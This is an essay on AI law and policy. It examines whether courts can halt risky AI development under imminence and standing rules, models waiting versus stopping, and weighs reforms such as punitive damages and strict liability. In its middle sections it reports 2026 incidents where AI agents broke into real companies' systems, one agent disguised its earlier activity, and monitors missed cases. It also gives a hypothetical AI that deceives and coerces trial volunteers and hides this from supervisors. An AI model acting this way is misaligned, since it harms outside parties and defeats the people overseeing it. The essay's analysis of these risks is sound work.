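In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the UN General Assembly's request. The judges held unanimously that all states, even those outside the climate treaties, must take appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the climate. The care a state owes depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, much as Justice Ryan proposed in the Illinois landfill case. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies.

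The same court had required an imminent peril in the Danube dam case because Hungary wanted an excuse for breaking a treaty. A duty to prevent harm, by contrast, sets how careful a state must be at all times, so it applies without proof that a disaster is near.

The opinion does not bind states, though other courts are likely to take it seriously. It relied on the IPCC's reports, and warming was already doing damage by 2025, so the judges did not have to decide how much care a state owes when the harm is entirely in the future and experts disagree about whether it will happen.

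### Does precaution oblige states to act?

The precautionary principle holds that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. Its best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, calls for "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. In 1991, Vanuatu's UN ambassador had said that small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence of climate change because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

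Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) quote this remark in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* and argue that it applies to AI. They contend that governments already have an international duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

Whether the principle binds every state is unsettled. Many environmental treaties include it, and EU courts also apply it to health and consumer safety. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as a general rule. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a "trend" toward making it part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Some scholars think it still applies only to the environment.

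Lawyers also disagree about what it requires. The most modest reading permits governments to restrict a product before anyone has proved it dangerous. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body allowed governments to rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that banned certain AI models could now use this argument against a trading partner's complaint, without claiming that a catastrophe was near.

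Druzin and his coauthors want a stronger principle that obliges governments to act. They also think developers should have to prove their systems safe before selling them. They acknowledge that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a treaty on a shared river.

Druzin and colleagues try to turn precaution into an enforceable duty by combining it with the right to life. The Human Rights Committee has said that states must protect people from "reasonably foreseeable" threats and has endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental dangers. They argue that if experts cannot rule out that AI will kill everyone, governments must assess the risk and pass laws to control it. Their article does not specify what those laws should contain.

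Critics object to applying the precautionary principle to AI at all. The law professor John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential risk is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, has criticized strong versions of the principle as paralyzing, because both action and inaction can cause harm. But as Druzin and his coauthors point out, Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can determine. He would accept a large margin of safety there, provided governments chose the cheapest way to get it.

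This is a good argument for regulating AI, but it does not establish that international law already requires it. Some of the precedents are weaker than the article suggests. In *Billy v. Australia*, which it cites, the Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising seas posed to islanders within 10 to 15 years, but rejected the right-to-life claim for the same reason as in Teitiota's case. The islanders won on their rights to family life and culture, which the sea was already damaging.

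### A climate precedent without a climate panel

The Dutch judges relied on a 2007 report from a scientific panel that governments had created in 1988. The UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI only in 2025. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and his coauthors cite, over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as a nuclear war, which is alarming but far from a consensus.

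Even if AI researchers agreed about the danger, they would need something to measure. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, so scientists can work out a global budget and divide it among countries. A limit on the computing power used to train AI cannot work in the same way, because better training methods let developers build equally capable systems with less computing power. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to cause a catastrophe, or how to divide a limit among countries.

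A claimant could avoid both problems by comparing AI with a dangerous factory rather than the climate. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must regulate hazardous industrial activities, including private ones. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) arose from a methane explosion at a garbage dump in Istanbul that killed 39 people in nearby homes. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier. The court held that a state must have rules for how hazardous activities are licensed, operated, secured and supervised.

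This is the most promising part of the argument for an existing duty to regulate AI. It does not depend on the disputed status of the precautionary principle. One expert report about one dump was enough to put the authorities on notice. It also partly answers the objection that human rights treaties bind only states, because a state can violate them by leaving a dangerous company unregulated.

But the ruling came after people had died, and the way rotting garbage produces methane was well understood. For AI, the break-ins of 2026 are a comparable warning about agents that developers fail to contain. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. A court that accepted the comparison would probably require a government to supervise developers and investigate accidents, but would let it choose the means and would be unlikely to order a halt to development.

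A claimant would also need somewhere to sue. The United States has joined the treaty that the Human Rights Committee monitors but has not accepted individual complaints, and China has never ratified the treaty. Neither country belongs to the European human rights system. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for environmental harm they cause to people abroad, but the United States has not accepted that court's authority. The European court took a narrower view in 2024, when it refused to let six young people from Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions.

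Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Britain is a party to the European Convention. People in Britain could therefore argue that their government supervises the company too loosely. They would have to try the British courts first. If they then went to the European Court of Human Rights as an association, the judges would need to decide whether the rule that helped the Swiss women also covers AI. Otherwise, each of them might have to prove the kind of specific and imminent personal danger that Mühleberg's neighbors could not show.

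## Does the requirement serve its purposes when the danger is a system not yet built?

An imminence requirement only partly serves its purposes when the danger is a system not yet built. It still protects developers from orders based on guesswork, and it still leaves most policy to elected bodies. But the main reason for making people wait is that they will be able to decide better later, and with an unbuilt system, it may be too late by then to prevent the harm.

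### What waiting achieves

Waiting has already improved the evidence about AI. When Hunt sued OpenAI in May 2025, he could describe only what might happen, but eighteen months later the nonprofits in California could cite agents that had broken into other companies' computers. Still, the best evidence about a more capable system is how it behaves, which nobody can observe until it exists.

Waiting is also supposed to leave time for milder measures, as it usually does in self-defense. But with a dangerous technology, milder measures may be available only early on. Before a training run, a judge could order an outside test or better containment. If the finished system had copied itself onto thousands of computers, the remaining options might be to shut down data centers or parts of the internet.

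Ferzan's argument from liberty does not fit AI developers well. The jealous husband in her example has planned nothing and would lose his life. A frontier developer has bought chips, hired engineers and announced its goal, and an order would delay its work and cost it money. Still, the developer does not mean to hurt anyone, and much of its work is useful. Its liberty is a good reason to demand solid evidence that a planned system is dangerous, but a weaker reason to demand that the danger be imminent.

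Courts also use the requirement to decide which plaintiffs may sue. According to *Smoke and Mirrors*, standing should keep out people who sue for ideological reasons without a personal stake and let in those who face a real risk, but it sometimes does the opposite. The risk of extinction makes it impossible to separate the two groups this way, because a lifelong campaigner and someone who has never thought about AI face the same danger.

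Deference to elected bodies makes sense as long as those bodies can act in time. If Congress does nothing, a court that defers to it leaves the decision to the developers. Defenders of deference can reply that inaction is also a choice, and voters can punish their representatives for it. Children and foreigners have as much to lose as anyone and cannot vote in American elections, but they have no say over American judges either.

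### The case for keeping the requirement

Many predicted catastrophes never came, and acting early on a bad forecast can also do irreversible harm. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines that decade killed a small fraction of that number. Fear of overpopulation helped justify a campaign in India that sterilized millions of people in 1976 and 1977, many of them against their will.

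Courts have also delayed work that turned out to be harmless. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a plan by University of California scientists to spray genetically engineered bacteria on potato plants to protect them from frost. Critics feared that the bacteria would spread and perhaps affect rainfall. An appeals court upheld the order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), because the National Institutes of Health had approved the experiment without properly assessing its environmental effects. When scientists ran field tests in 1987, the bacteria did no damage. But opponents of the imminence requirement can cite the same case, because the judges acted without finding that harm was near, and the delay did no serious harm to agriculture.

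A list of failed predictions also includes some that failed because people believed them. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the worst forecasts of skin cancer did not come true.

Judges are badly placed to rank speculative risks, because they hear about one at a time. A plaintiff who wants to stop an AI system will present evidence about that system and none about a pandemic it might help to prevent. A legislature or a large agency can at least compare the two risks.

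A low threshold would also give opponents of a project many chances to stop it. Suppose 100 people sue over the same training run before different judges, and each judge has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly granting a halt. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Appeals would correct some of these mistakes, and judges do not decide independently. But opponents would need to win only one case to stop the run, and a competitor could pay for some of the suits.

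Delay means lost lives as well as lost money. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent even 5 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 3 million more deaths. Nobody knows whether 5 percent is realistic, but people who want a halt also have to guess how large the benefits would be, even if their guess is zero.

Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005) explains why such losses are easy to ignore. He argues that the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, and if the picture is frightening enough, they stop asking how probable the danger is. Decades of films have made a machine uprising much easier to picture than a patient who dies because a drug arrived two years late.

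One reply is that this habit also makes people ignore dangers that have no precedent, as Sunstein acknowledges. Few people worried about a flu pandemic in 2017, although one had killed tens of millions a century before. Nobody has ever seen an AI catastrophe. Another reply is that Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can determine. Because he would look for the cheapest adequate protection, his criticism is a stronger objection to a freeze than to mandatory testing.

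### The case against it

The danger from an AI system may become certain only when it is too late to stop it. David Collingridge described a similar dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not know what needs changing. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge was thinking of cars and nuclear reactors, which do not resist being switched off. An AI system that could evade its developer's controls would make the dilemma worse, and a court could not remedy extinction by awarding damages.

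Richard Posner, the judge behind the injunction formula, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that people neglect improbable and unfamiliar disasters, and that governments should instead weigh them by cost and probability. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a figure he considered very conservative. On that figure, a collider with a 1 in 10 million chance each year of destroying the Earth would have an expected cost of $60 million a year, enough to matter in deciding whether to run it.

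Critics answer that the result depends on two numbers nobody can observe. If the true probability were 1 in 10 billion, the expected cost would be $60,000 a year, and no sensible official would worry about it. Posner responded by working backwards from what a government spends. If it spends $6 million a year to prevent a $600 trillion disaster, and that spending would eliminate the risk, the government is acting as though the yearly chance were no more than about 1 in 100 million. Officials can then ask whether any expert believes the chance is that low.

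This is a fairly good response to the charge of false precision, but it doesn't show that judges should do the arithmetic. Posner himself complained in the book that most lawyers know too little science. His argument supports giving remote catastrophes some weight more than it supports letting courts decide how much.

### When is it better to wait?

A simple model shows how the decision depends on warnings. Suppose that stopping a project now costs C. If people wait, there is a probability p that the danger is real. If it is, a usable warning comes in time with probability d, and they stop the project then, also at a cost of C. If no such warning comes, they lose L. Waiting costs nothing if the danger isn't real. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

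p × [dC + (1 − d)L],

and waiting is better while this is less than C.

If p is 5 percent and L is 100 times C, waiting is better than stopping now when 0.05 × [d + 100(1 − d)] is less than 1. This requires d, the chance of a timely warning, to exceed about 81 percent. If d is only 70 percent, the expected loss from waiting is about 1.5 times the loss from stopping now.

The required chance of a warning changes quickly with the other two numbers:

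| Chance that the danger is real | Loss is 20C | Loss is 100C | Loss is 1,000C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Waiting is always better | Any chance above 0% | 90% |
| 5% | Any chance above 0% | 81% | 98% |
| 10% | 53% | 91% | 99% |

If p × L is below C, the danger is too small to justify stopping even if no warning will ever come. Defenders of the requirement usually have this situation in mind, and they are right about it. But as the loss grows, the required chance of a warning approaches 100 percent, so the estimate of p needs evidence behind it, as it does under Justice Ryan's rule.

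The model leaves out gradual harm. Job losses and AI-assisted fraud build up over years, with many warning signs and chances to change course. An ordinary imminence requirement suits them much better than it suits a single irreversible event.

It also omits partial measures, which can cost less than either of its options. Suppose better monitoring costs 0.1C and raises the chance of a usable warning from 70 to 90 percent. Waiting with the monitoring then costs about 0.65C in total, compared with C for stopping now and 1.5C for waiting without it.

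If stopping later cost three times as much as stopping now, because customers had come to depend on the system, the required chance of a warning would rise only from 81 to 82 percent. Who bears the loss matters more. A developer can lose no more than its own value, however much others lose. If that value is 10C, its expected loss from waiting is at most half of C, so it would prefer to wait even if it expected no warning.

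Finally, a pause may fail because other developers continue. If stopping one group removes only half of the danger, whether they stop now or later, the chance of a warning needed to justify waiting falls from 81 to about 61 percent. If it removes a fifth or less, waiting is better as long as there is any chance of a warning. An alarming event might also persuade rivals to stop when an argument would not, and a later pause would then accomplish more than an early one.

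### Would a warning come in time?

A warning is usable only if a sign appears before the harm is irreversible, someone notices it, that person understands it and tells people who can act, and those people act in time. If each of these four steps has a 95 percent chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that all four succeed is about 81 percent, which is just enough in the 5 percent example.

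People have not been good at predicting how soon AI systems would gain new abilities. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If a judge deciding whether such a system was imminent had asked a typical expert in 2024 when it would arrive, the answer would probably have been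 almost three decades too late.

Epoch AI, a research group, reached a more favorable result. It found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most of the tests it checked. The exception was a test of hacking skill, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. Hacking is the ability behind the incidents of 2026. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) found that four of five settled predictions were wrong, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But it tracks the loudest public predictions, so it is a poor guide to what a careful expert would tell a court.

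These forecasts are mostly about ability, and a more able system isn't necessarily more dangerous. Todd adds that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. But if judges wait until most experts agree that a dangerous ability is near, they will probably act later than they intended.

Noticing trouble in an existing system should be easier, and the incidents of 2026 give some idea of how much easier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, responded fastest. From July 25 to 28, agents in one of its exercises took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a maintainer refused it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and contained the problem in about an hour.

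OpenAI took longer to understand what was happening. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that one team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between about July 10 and 12, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, nearly eight weeks after the first signs, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

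Anthropic started looking for intrusions only after OpenAI's public disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that on July 24 found three intrusions by its Claude models, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed. In August the company found a fourth intrusion, from January, which its first search had missed. Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May during a test by an outside firm. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google confirmed this in September. It is unclear when Google first knew.

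Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because they include only the incidents that someone found. Anthropic reduced that uncertainty for its own models when it later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Understanding an incident took time as well. In July, Anthropic considered its three cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been misinformed about their surroundings. By September, it had concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It also said that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

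There is a good argument that all this shows the ordinary legal approach working. The intrusions did limited damage and nobody died. The companies disclosed them, and state attorneys general soon had specific incidents to cite in their complaints. OpenAI, which called its incident a "warning shot", quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" that better controls and continued work on alignment could overcome this type of risk. AISI said it exists to uncover such behavior before more capable systems reach wide use. Aviation became safer in a similar way, as investigators learned from crashes and near misses.

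That argument holds if small failures come before large ones and remain visible. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but an agent in AISI's test edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. In December, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

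Monitoring has also improved since the summer. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behavior seen in its incidents. However, a separate monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case, because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning.

On this evidence, a 95 percent chance of success at each step looks too optimistic. Signs appeared early in 2026, but developers were slow to notice and sometimes slow to understand them. Anyone who puts the risk at 5 percent and the loss at 100C should therefore hesitate to rely on a timely warning. Someone who puts the risk at half a percent can accept all the facts about these incidents and still prefer to wait.

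## What reforms have been proposed, and would they work?

Scholars and legislators have proposed four ways to deal with the imminence requirement. Judges could accept smaller or less certain risks as injuries. Legislatures could let more people sue. Courts could make developers pay for the danger they create, through damages or compulsory insurance. Legislatures could also license or ban dangerous AI work, so that nobody has to persuade a judge that harm is near. Most of the standing proposals come from environmental and privacy disputes, while most of the liability proposals were written for AI.

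### Accepting smaller risks as injuries

Suppose a teacher in Denver sues an AI developer in federal court to stop a planned training run. Her experts give a reasoned estimate that the finished system would have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, including her. Under current law, a judge who requires a "certainly impending" injury would dismiss the case, while one who applies the "substantial risk" wording might let it continue.

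Jonathan Nash, an American law professor, has proposed two tests that would help Elena. In a 2008 essay written after *Massachusetts v. EPA*, he argued that courts should apply the precautionary principle to standing and hear claims about catastrophic, irreversible harm even if its probability is uncertain. Elena could then sue even if her experts could not agree on a probability, which is the usual difficulty with AI. Angstadt (2025) observes in *Revisiting Precaution in Domestic Climate Change Litigation* that arguments in American climate suits increasingly draw on principles of international environmental law, but the Supreme Court has not made precaution part of the standing test. But under Nash's test, a plaintiff with no evidence could also describe a catastrophe of uncertain probability. The German judges in the collider case required a coherent account of how the disaster would happen,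 and an American version would need a similar condition.

Nash (2013), in *Standing's expected value*, instead uses arithmetic to argue that a risk of death is itself a loss. If the government destroys an investment that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth $1 million, the owner has lost something worth $100, even though the investment would probably have proved worthless. By the same reasoning, a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying came to $60 at the value the government then put on a life. Elena's 1 percent chance comes to $130,000 at today's figure of roughly $13 million.

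Some object that judges cannot calculate expected losses. Nash replies that judges already estimate risks when they set bail or consider a preliminary injunction. Their task here would be easier, because they would only have to decide whether the expected loss is above zero. But almost any risk passes that test. A one-in-a-billion chance of death amounts to an expected loss of about 1.3 cents, so Elena could sue over the risk from a toaster. Sand also favors expected value but would use it to decide whether a risk is "substantial", which would at least give judges a reason to dismiss the toaster case.

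Nash sees one remaining barrier, the rule against generalized grievances. He considers it a matter of judicial prudence, which Congress could remove. A year after his article, the Supreme Court said in *Lexmark v. Static Control* that the rule comes from the Constitution. Elena's claim could still survive because it concerns a risk to her own life, but if judges applied the rule to her, Congress could not simply repeal it.

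F. Andrew Hessick, another law professor, argued in 2012 that Article III does not require a risk to be of any particular size. He complained that the existing limits make results unpredictable and make judges appear to decide according to their personal biases. On his view, Elena could sue, and so could someone facing a far smaller risk. This could lead to a flood of trivial suits, although few people would pay a lawyer to litigate over 1.3 cents.

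Bradley and Young (2024), in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*, think judges should ask who gets to decide whether a risk is serious enough, and should usually look for the answer in the law under which the plaintiff is suing. They think it is a mistake to look for the right percentage, because Article III doesn't contain one and the probability of an injury depends on how a judge describes the injury. For example, if thieves steal a customer's data, the chance that they will use it may be small, but the customer is certain to be exposed to that risk.

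They would also largely abolish imminence as a separate part of standing and leave questions of timing to the ripeness doctrine. This would suit a case about an unbuilt system fairly well. While the developer was still choosing a design, a judge could reasonably tell Elena to come back later. Once the developer had set a date for the training run, the judge would have more to examine, and Elena might lose her last chance to prevent the harm if she had to wait.

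But Elena's case would depend on which law she sued under. If Congress had made it illegal to expose people to an unreasonable risk of death from AI, she could base her claim on her exposure to that risk. If she relied on ordinary nuisance law, she would still have to prove that harm was highly probable. Bradley and Young also admit that parts of their scheme conflict with the Supreme Court's statements in some cases, though they think the scheme explains the Court's decisions.

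| Test | Can Elena sue over a 1 percent risk? | What if experts cannot agree on a figure? |
|---|---|---|
| "Certainly impending" | No | No |
| "Substantial risk" | Possibly | Possibly, if even the lowest credible estimate is substantial |
| Nash's precaution test | Yes | Yes, if the harm is catastrophic and irreversible |
| Nash's expected-value test | Yes, unless the judge calls the harm a generalized grievance | Yes, if the risk is above zero |
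| Hessick | Yes | Yes, if there is some real risk |
| Bradley and Young | Yes, if the law she sues under protects people from that risk | That law would determine who decides |

None of these tests would be enough for Elena to win her case. She would still have to identify a law that the developer was breaking. To stop the training run before trial, she would also have to show under *Winter* that irreparable harm was *likely*, and a 1 percent risk is not enough. But she would gain a chance to see the developer's internal test results, which might show that the risk is higher than 1 percent or that her experts were wrong.

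*What is Standing Good For?*, an economic defense of standing in the Virginia Law Review, raises a more basic objection. It argues that when one government action affects many people in a similar way, open access to the courts can lead to inefficient results because those people cannot easily bargain with one another. The same problem would arise with AI. Elena might want the training run stopped, while a neighbor with an incurable disease might accept a 1 percent risk for a chance at a treatment. If either can get an injunction, that person decides for both. But the developer makes that decision if nobody can sue, so this is a better argument for a public decision than for denying Elena standing.

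### Giving more people the right to sue

Congress could help Elena without waiting for the Supreme Court to change its position, but *TransUnion* limits how. Congress can create a new legal right, and judges must give some weight to its view of which harms are real, but a person who sues in federal court over a violation must still have a concrete injury. The majority gave the example of a factory that illegally pollutes land in Maine. The landowner can sue, but a Hawaii resident unaffected by the pollution cannot, even if a statute allows anyone to sue.

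In *TransUnion*, the Supreme Court gave the example of a factory in Maine whose pollution harms a nearby landowner but not a resident of Hawaii. An AI system that might kill everybody would endanger both people equally. A statute could therefore identify exposure to a specified AI risk as a harm and let exposed people seek an injunction, though under *TransUnion* it probably could not give them damages for exposure alone.

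Congress has more freedom to loosen standing requirements when it creates procedural rights. *The Standing Doctrine's Dirty Little Secret* (Lee and Ellis, 2012) reports that federal courts have consistently let Congress relax or even eliminate the usual requirements when a statute gives people a right to have the government follow a procedure. *Lujan* includes an example that closely fits AI systems not yet built. Someone who lives beside the site of a planned dam can challenge the government's failure to study its environmental effects, even though the dam will not be finished for many years and the study might not change anything.

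Congress could likewise require a federal agency to complete a safety review before a company starts a very large training run, and let people sue if the agency skipped it. This would deal with both immediacy and redressability, and environmental lawyers have used this approach for decades. But the plaintiff would still need a concrete interest of their own. The statute in *Lujan* let "any person" sue, and the conservation groups still lost. Elena would have to persuade a judge that the threat to her life resembles the neighbor's interest in the dam rather than a citizen's interest in seeing the law obeyed. Even if she won, the court would order the review but would not ban the training run.

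Mank, a law professor at the University of Cincinnati, proposed in 2008 giving states a similarly relaxed standing test when they sue to protect their residents. This would help most in a suit against a federal agency that had failed to act on AI. The Supreme Court has since become warier of such suits. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states could not challenge the federal government's decisions about which immigrants to arrest, even though those decisions cost them money.

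Bounty suits don't require the plaintiff to have been injured. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has cheated the federal government and keep up to 30 percent of what the government recovers. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed this because the government was injured and had in effect assigned part of its claim to the person suing. Congress could make it an offense to start a large training run without a required test, with a penalty payable to the government, and offer a share to whoever sued. An engineer who knew that a company had skipped the test could then sue immediately, without having to argue that the system might cause a catastrophe.

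Bounty suits were not designed for AI, and they have three drawbacks. First, a developer that skips a required test may have to pay a penalty, but the penalty doesn't stop the training run. Second, the suits may be unconstitutional. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that a person who brings one exercises government power without a proper appointment. Third, people who sue for a bounty look for violations that are easy to prove, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones, as the lawyers who sued California's car repair shops did.

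Attorneys general need less help, since some, like Florida's, can already seek an order before a violation has happened. A legislature could also let them ask a judge to halt an AI training run that posed an unreasonable risk of mass death. The statute should say how much risk is enough. Otherwise judges may apply the traditional requirement that irreparable harm be likely, as the Supreme Court told federal judges to do in *Starbucks v. McKinney*. The main objection is that this power would give one state official great influence over a national industry.

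A guardian for future generations would represent people who cannot vote or sue because they have not been born. In 1972 Christopher Stone, a law professor, proposed similar guardians to speak in court for forests and rivers. In 1993 the Philippine Supreme Court let a group of children sue over logging licenses on behalf of future generations. Since 2016 Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and recommend changes but cannot stop a project.

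American courts have been less receptive. In *Juliana v. United States*, a climate case, the plaintiffs included the scientist James Hansen as guardian for future generations. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2020 because it thought judges could not provide the remedy, and having a guardian does not solve that problem. For AI, a guardian is also hardly needed if a dangerous system is only years away, because many living people are at risk. Extinction raises another difficulty, because the people the guardian represents would never be born, and it is hard to say that somebody who never exists has suffered a personal injury.

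### Charging developers for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes keeping the rules on standing and changing what developers pay. He argues that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave nobody to sue. He would therefore make developers pay for catastrophic risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have been far worse.

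Courts would impose the charge through punitive damages, which they award on top of compensation. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 in harm. A jury finds that releasing the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 plaintiffs receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

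This reform avoids the imminence requirement because the plaintiffs have already been hurt, which gives them standing, and they seek money rather than an order about the future. The jury still has to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but it does so after the system has failed and experts have seen how it failed.

The example works only if the developer was certain to face the smaller case. Suppose instead that the trial had only a 10 percent chance of going wrong in this way. The developer would then expect to pay a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million, for a risk that costs the public $2 billion. The fuller formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, can correct for this. The punitive award to one plaintiff is

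S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

N is the expected cost of the harm that could never be compensated, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, $100,000. CT is the total compensable harm that the developer should have *expected*, which is 10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, compared with the other injuries the system might cause. If precautions that halved the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. Suppose the link is equally close for every injury, so that the fraction is 1. Then

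S = $2 billion × ($100,000 ÷ $1 million) = $200 million.

Together, the 100 plaintiffs would receive $20 billion. The developer had a 10 percent chance of paying that, so its expected payment was $2 billion, the full cost of the risk.

But the developer may not be able to pay $20 billion. If everything it owns is worth $5 billion, its expected payment falls to $500 million, a quarter of the risk it created. Weil acknowledges this limit in *Your AI Breaks It?*. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the developer and its insurers could pay for, but only ten times as large if there are ten. In the example there are 50 near misses for each catastrophe (10 percent ÷ 0.2 percent), so covering a $1 trillion catastrophe requires a developer that can pay $20 billion.

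The agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 are some evidence that near misses happen. But they don't show how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe, and a system that hid its intentions until it could do serious damage might produce none. Developers could also learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without making a large one less likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes this danger and says it is why the formula must give so much weight to the link between the small harm and the large one.

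A jury would have to estimate N, and Weil hopes that AI evaluators will help. Evaluators could estimate the chance that a system was able to cause a particular disaster, and the chance that it would do so if able. If these were 5 percent and 4 percent, multiplying them would give a 0.2 percent chance of that disaster. The jury would have to base its estimate on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system.

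Putting a value on the loss is an even bigger problem. Weil also mentions a 1 in 1 million chance of human extinction. If eight billion lives are worth $13 million each, the charge for that risk is about $104 billion. If extinction is instead valued at Posner's figure of $600 trillion, the charge is $600 million. Two juries could accept the same evidence about the danger and reach awards that differ by a factor of more than 170. Weil replies that a regulator would face the same uncertainty earlier, when it knew less, which is true, but a regulator sets one rule for everyone.

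Existing law on punitive damages is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Plaintiffs ordinarily have to prove malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be difficult in most AI cases. A state legislature could change that requirement, but not the limits the Supreme Court has found in the Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be valid. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's example, and 2,000 to 1 in the version with a 10 percent chance of failure. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not parties to the case.

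His best precedent is *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. That potential damage was to the victim and perhaps to others like it, on a scale of millions of dollars, so a charge for endangering all of humanity would go far beyond the precedent.

### Strict liability

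Weil wants courts to treat developing frontier AI like blasting rock with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the harm that results, however careful they were. He argues that the inquiry in ordinary negligence cases is too narrow. After a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. A developer that followed every accepted safety practice might therefore escape liability even if no accepted practice made its system safe.

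Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, strict liability applies to an activity that is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable, highly significant risk even when everyone is careful. Weil thinks frontier AI meets both conditions, but he accepts that the second is controversial and that applying the rule to a software project would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation".

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains why courts might refuse to impose strict liability. They have generally not imposed it on companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to the people who use them. As more developers build powerful models, the activity may also become too common to qualify. Strict liability also makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, although it can't collect payment for all the good it does, so it might withhold a useful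 medical model. Ramakrishnan also rejects Weil's account of negligence, arguing that a court can find it negligent to release a product at all. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision in which the court said so about drugs too harmful for anyone to use.

His most important argument concerns bankruptcy. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1 percent chance of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, being careful might persuade a jury not to hold it liable, so it has some reason to choose the safer release.

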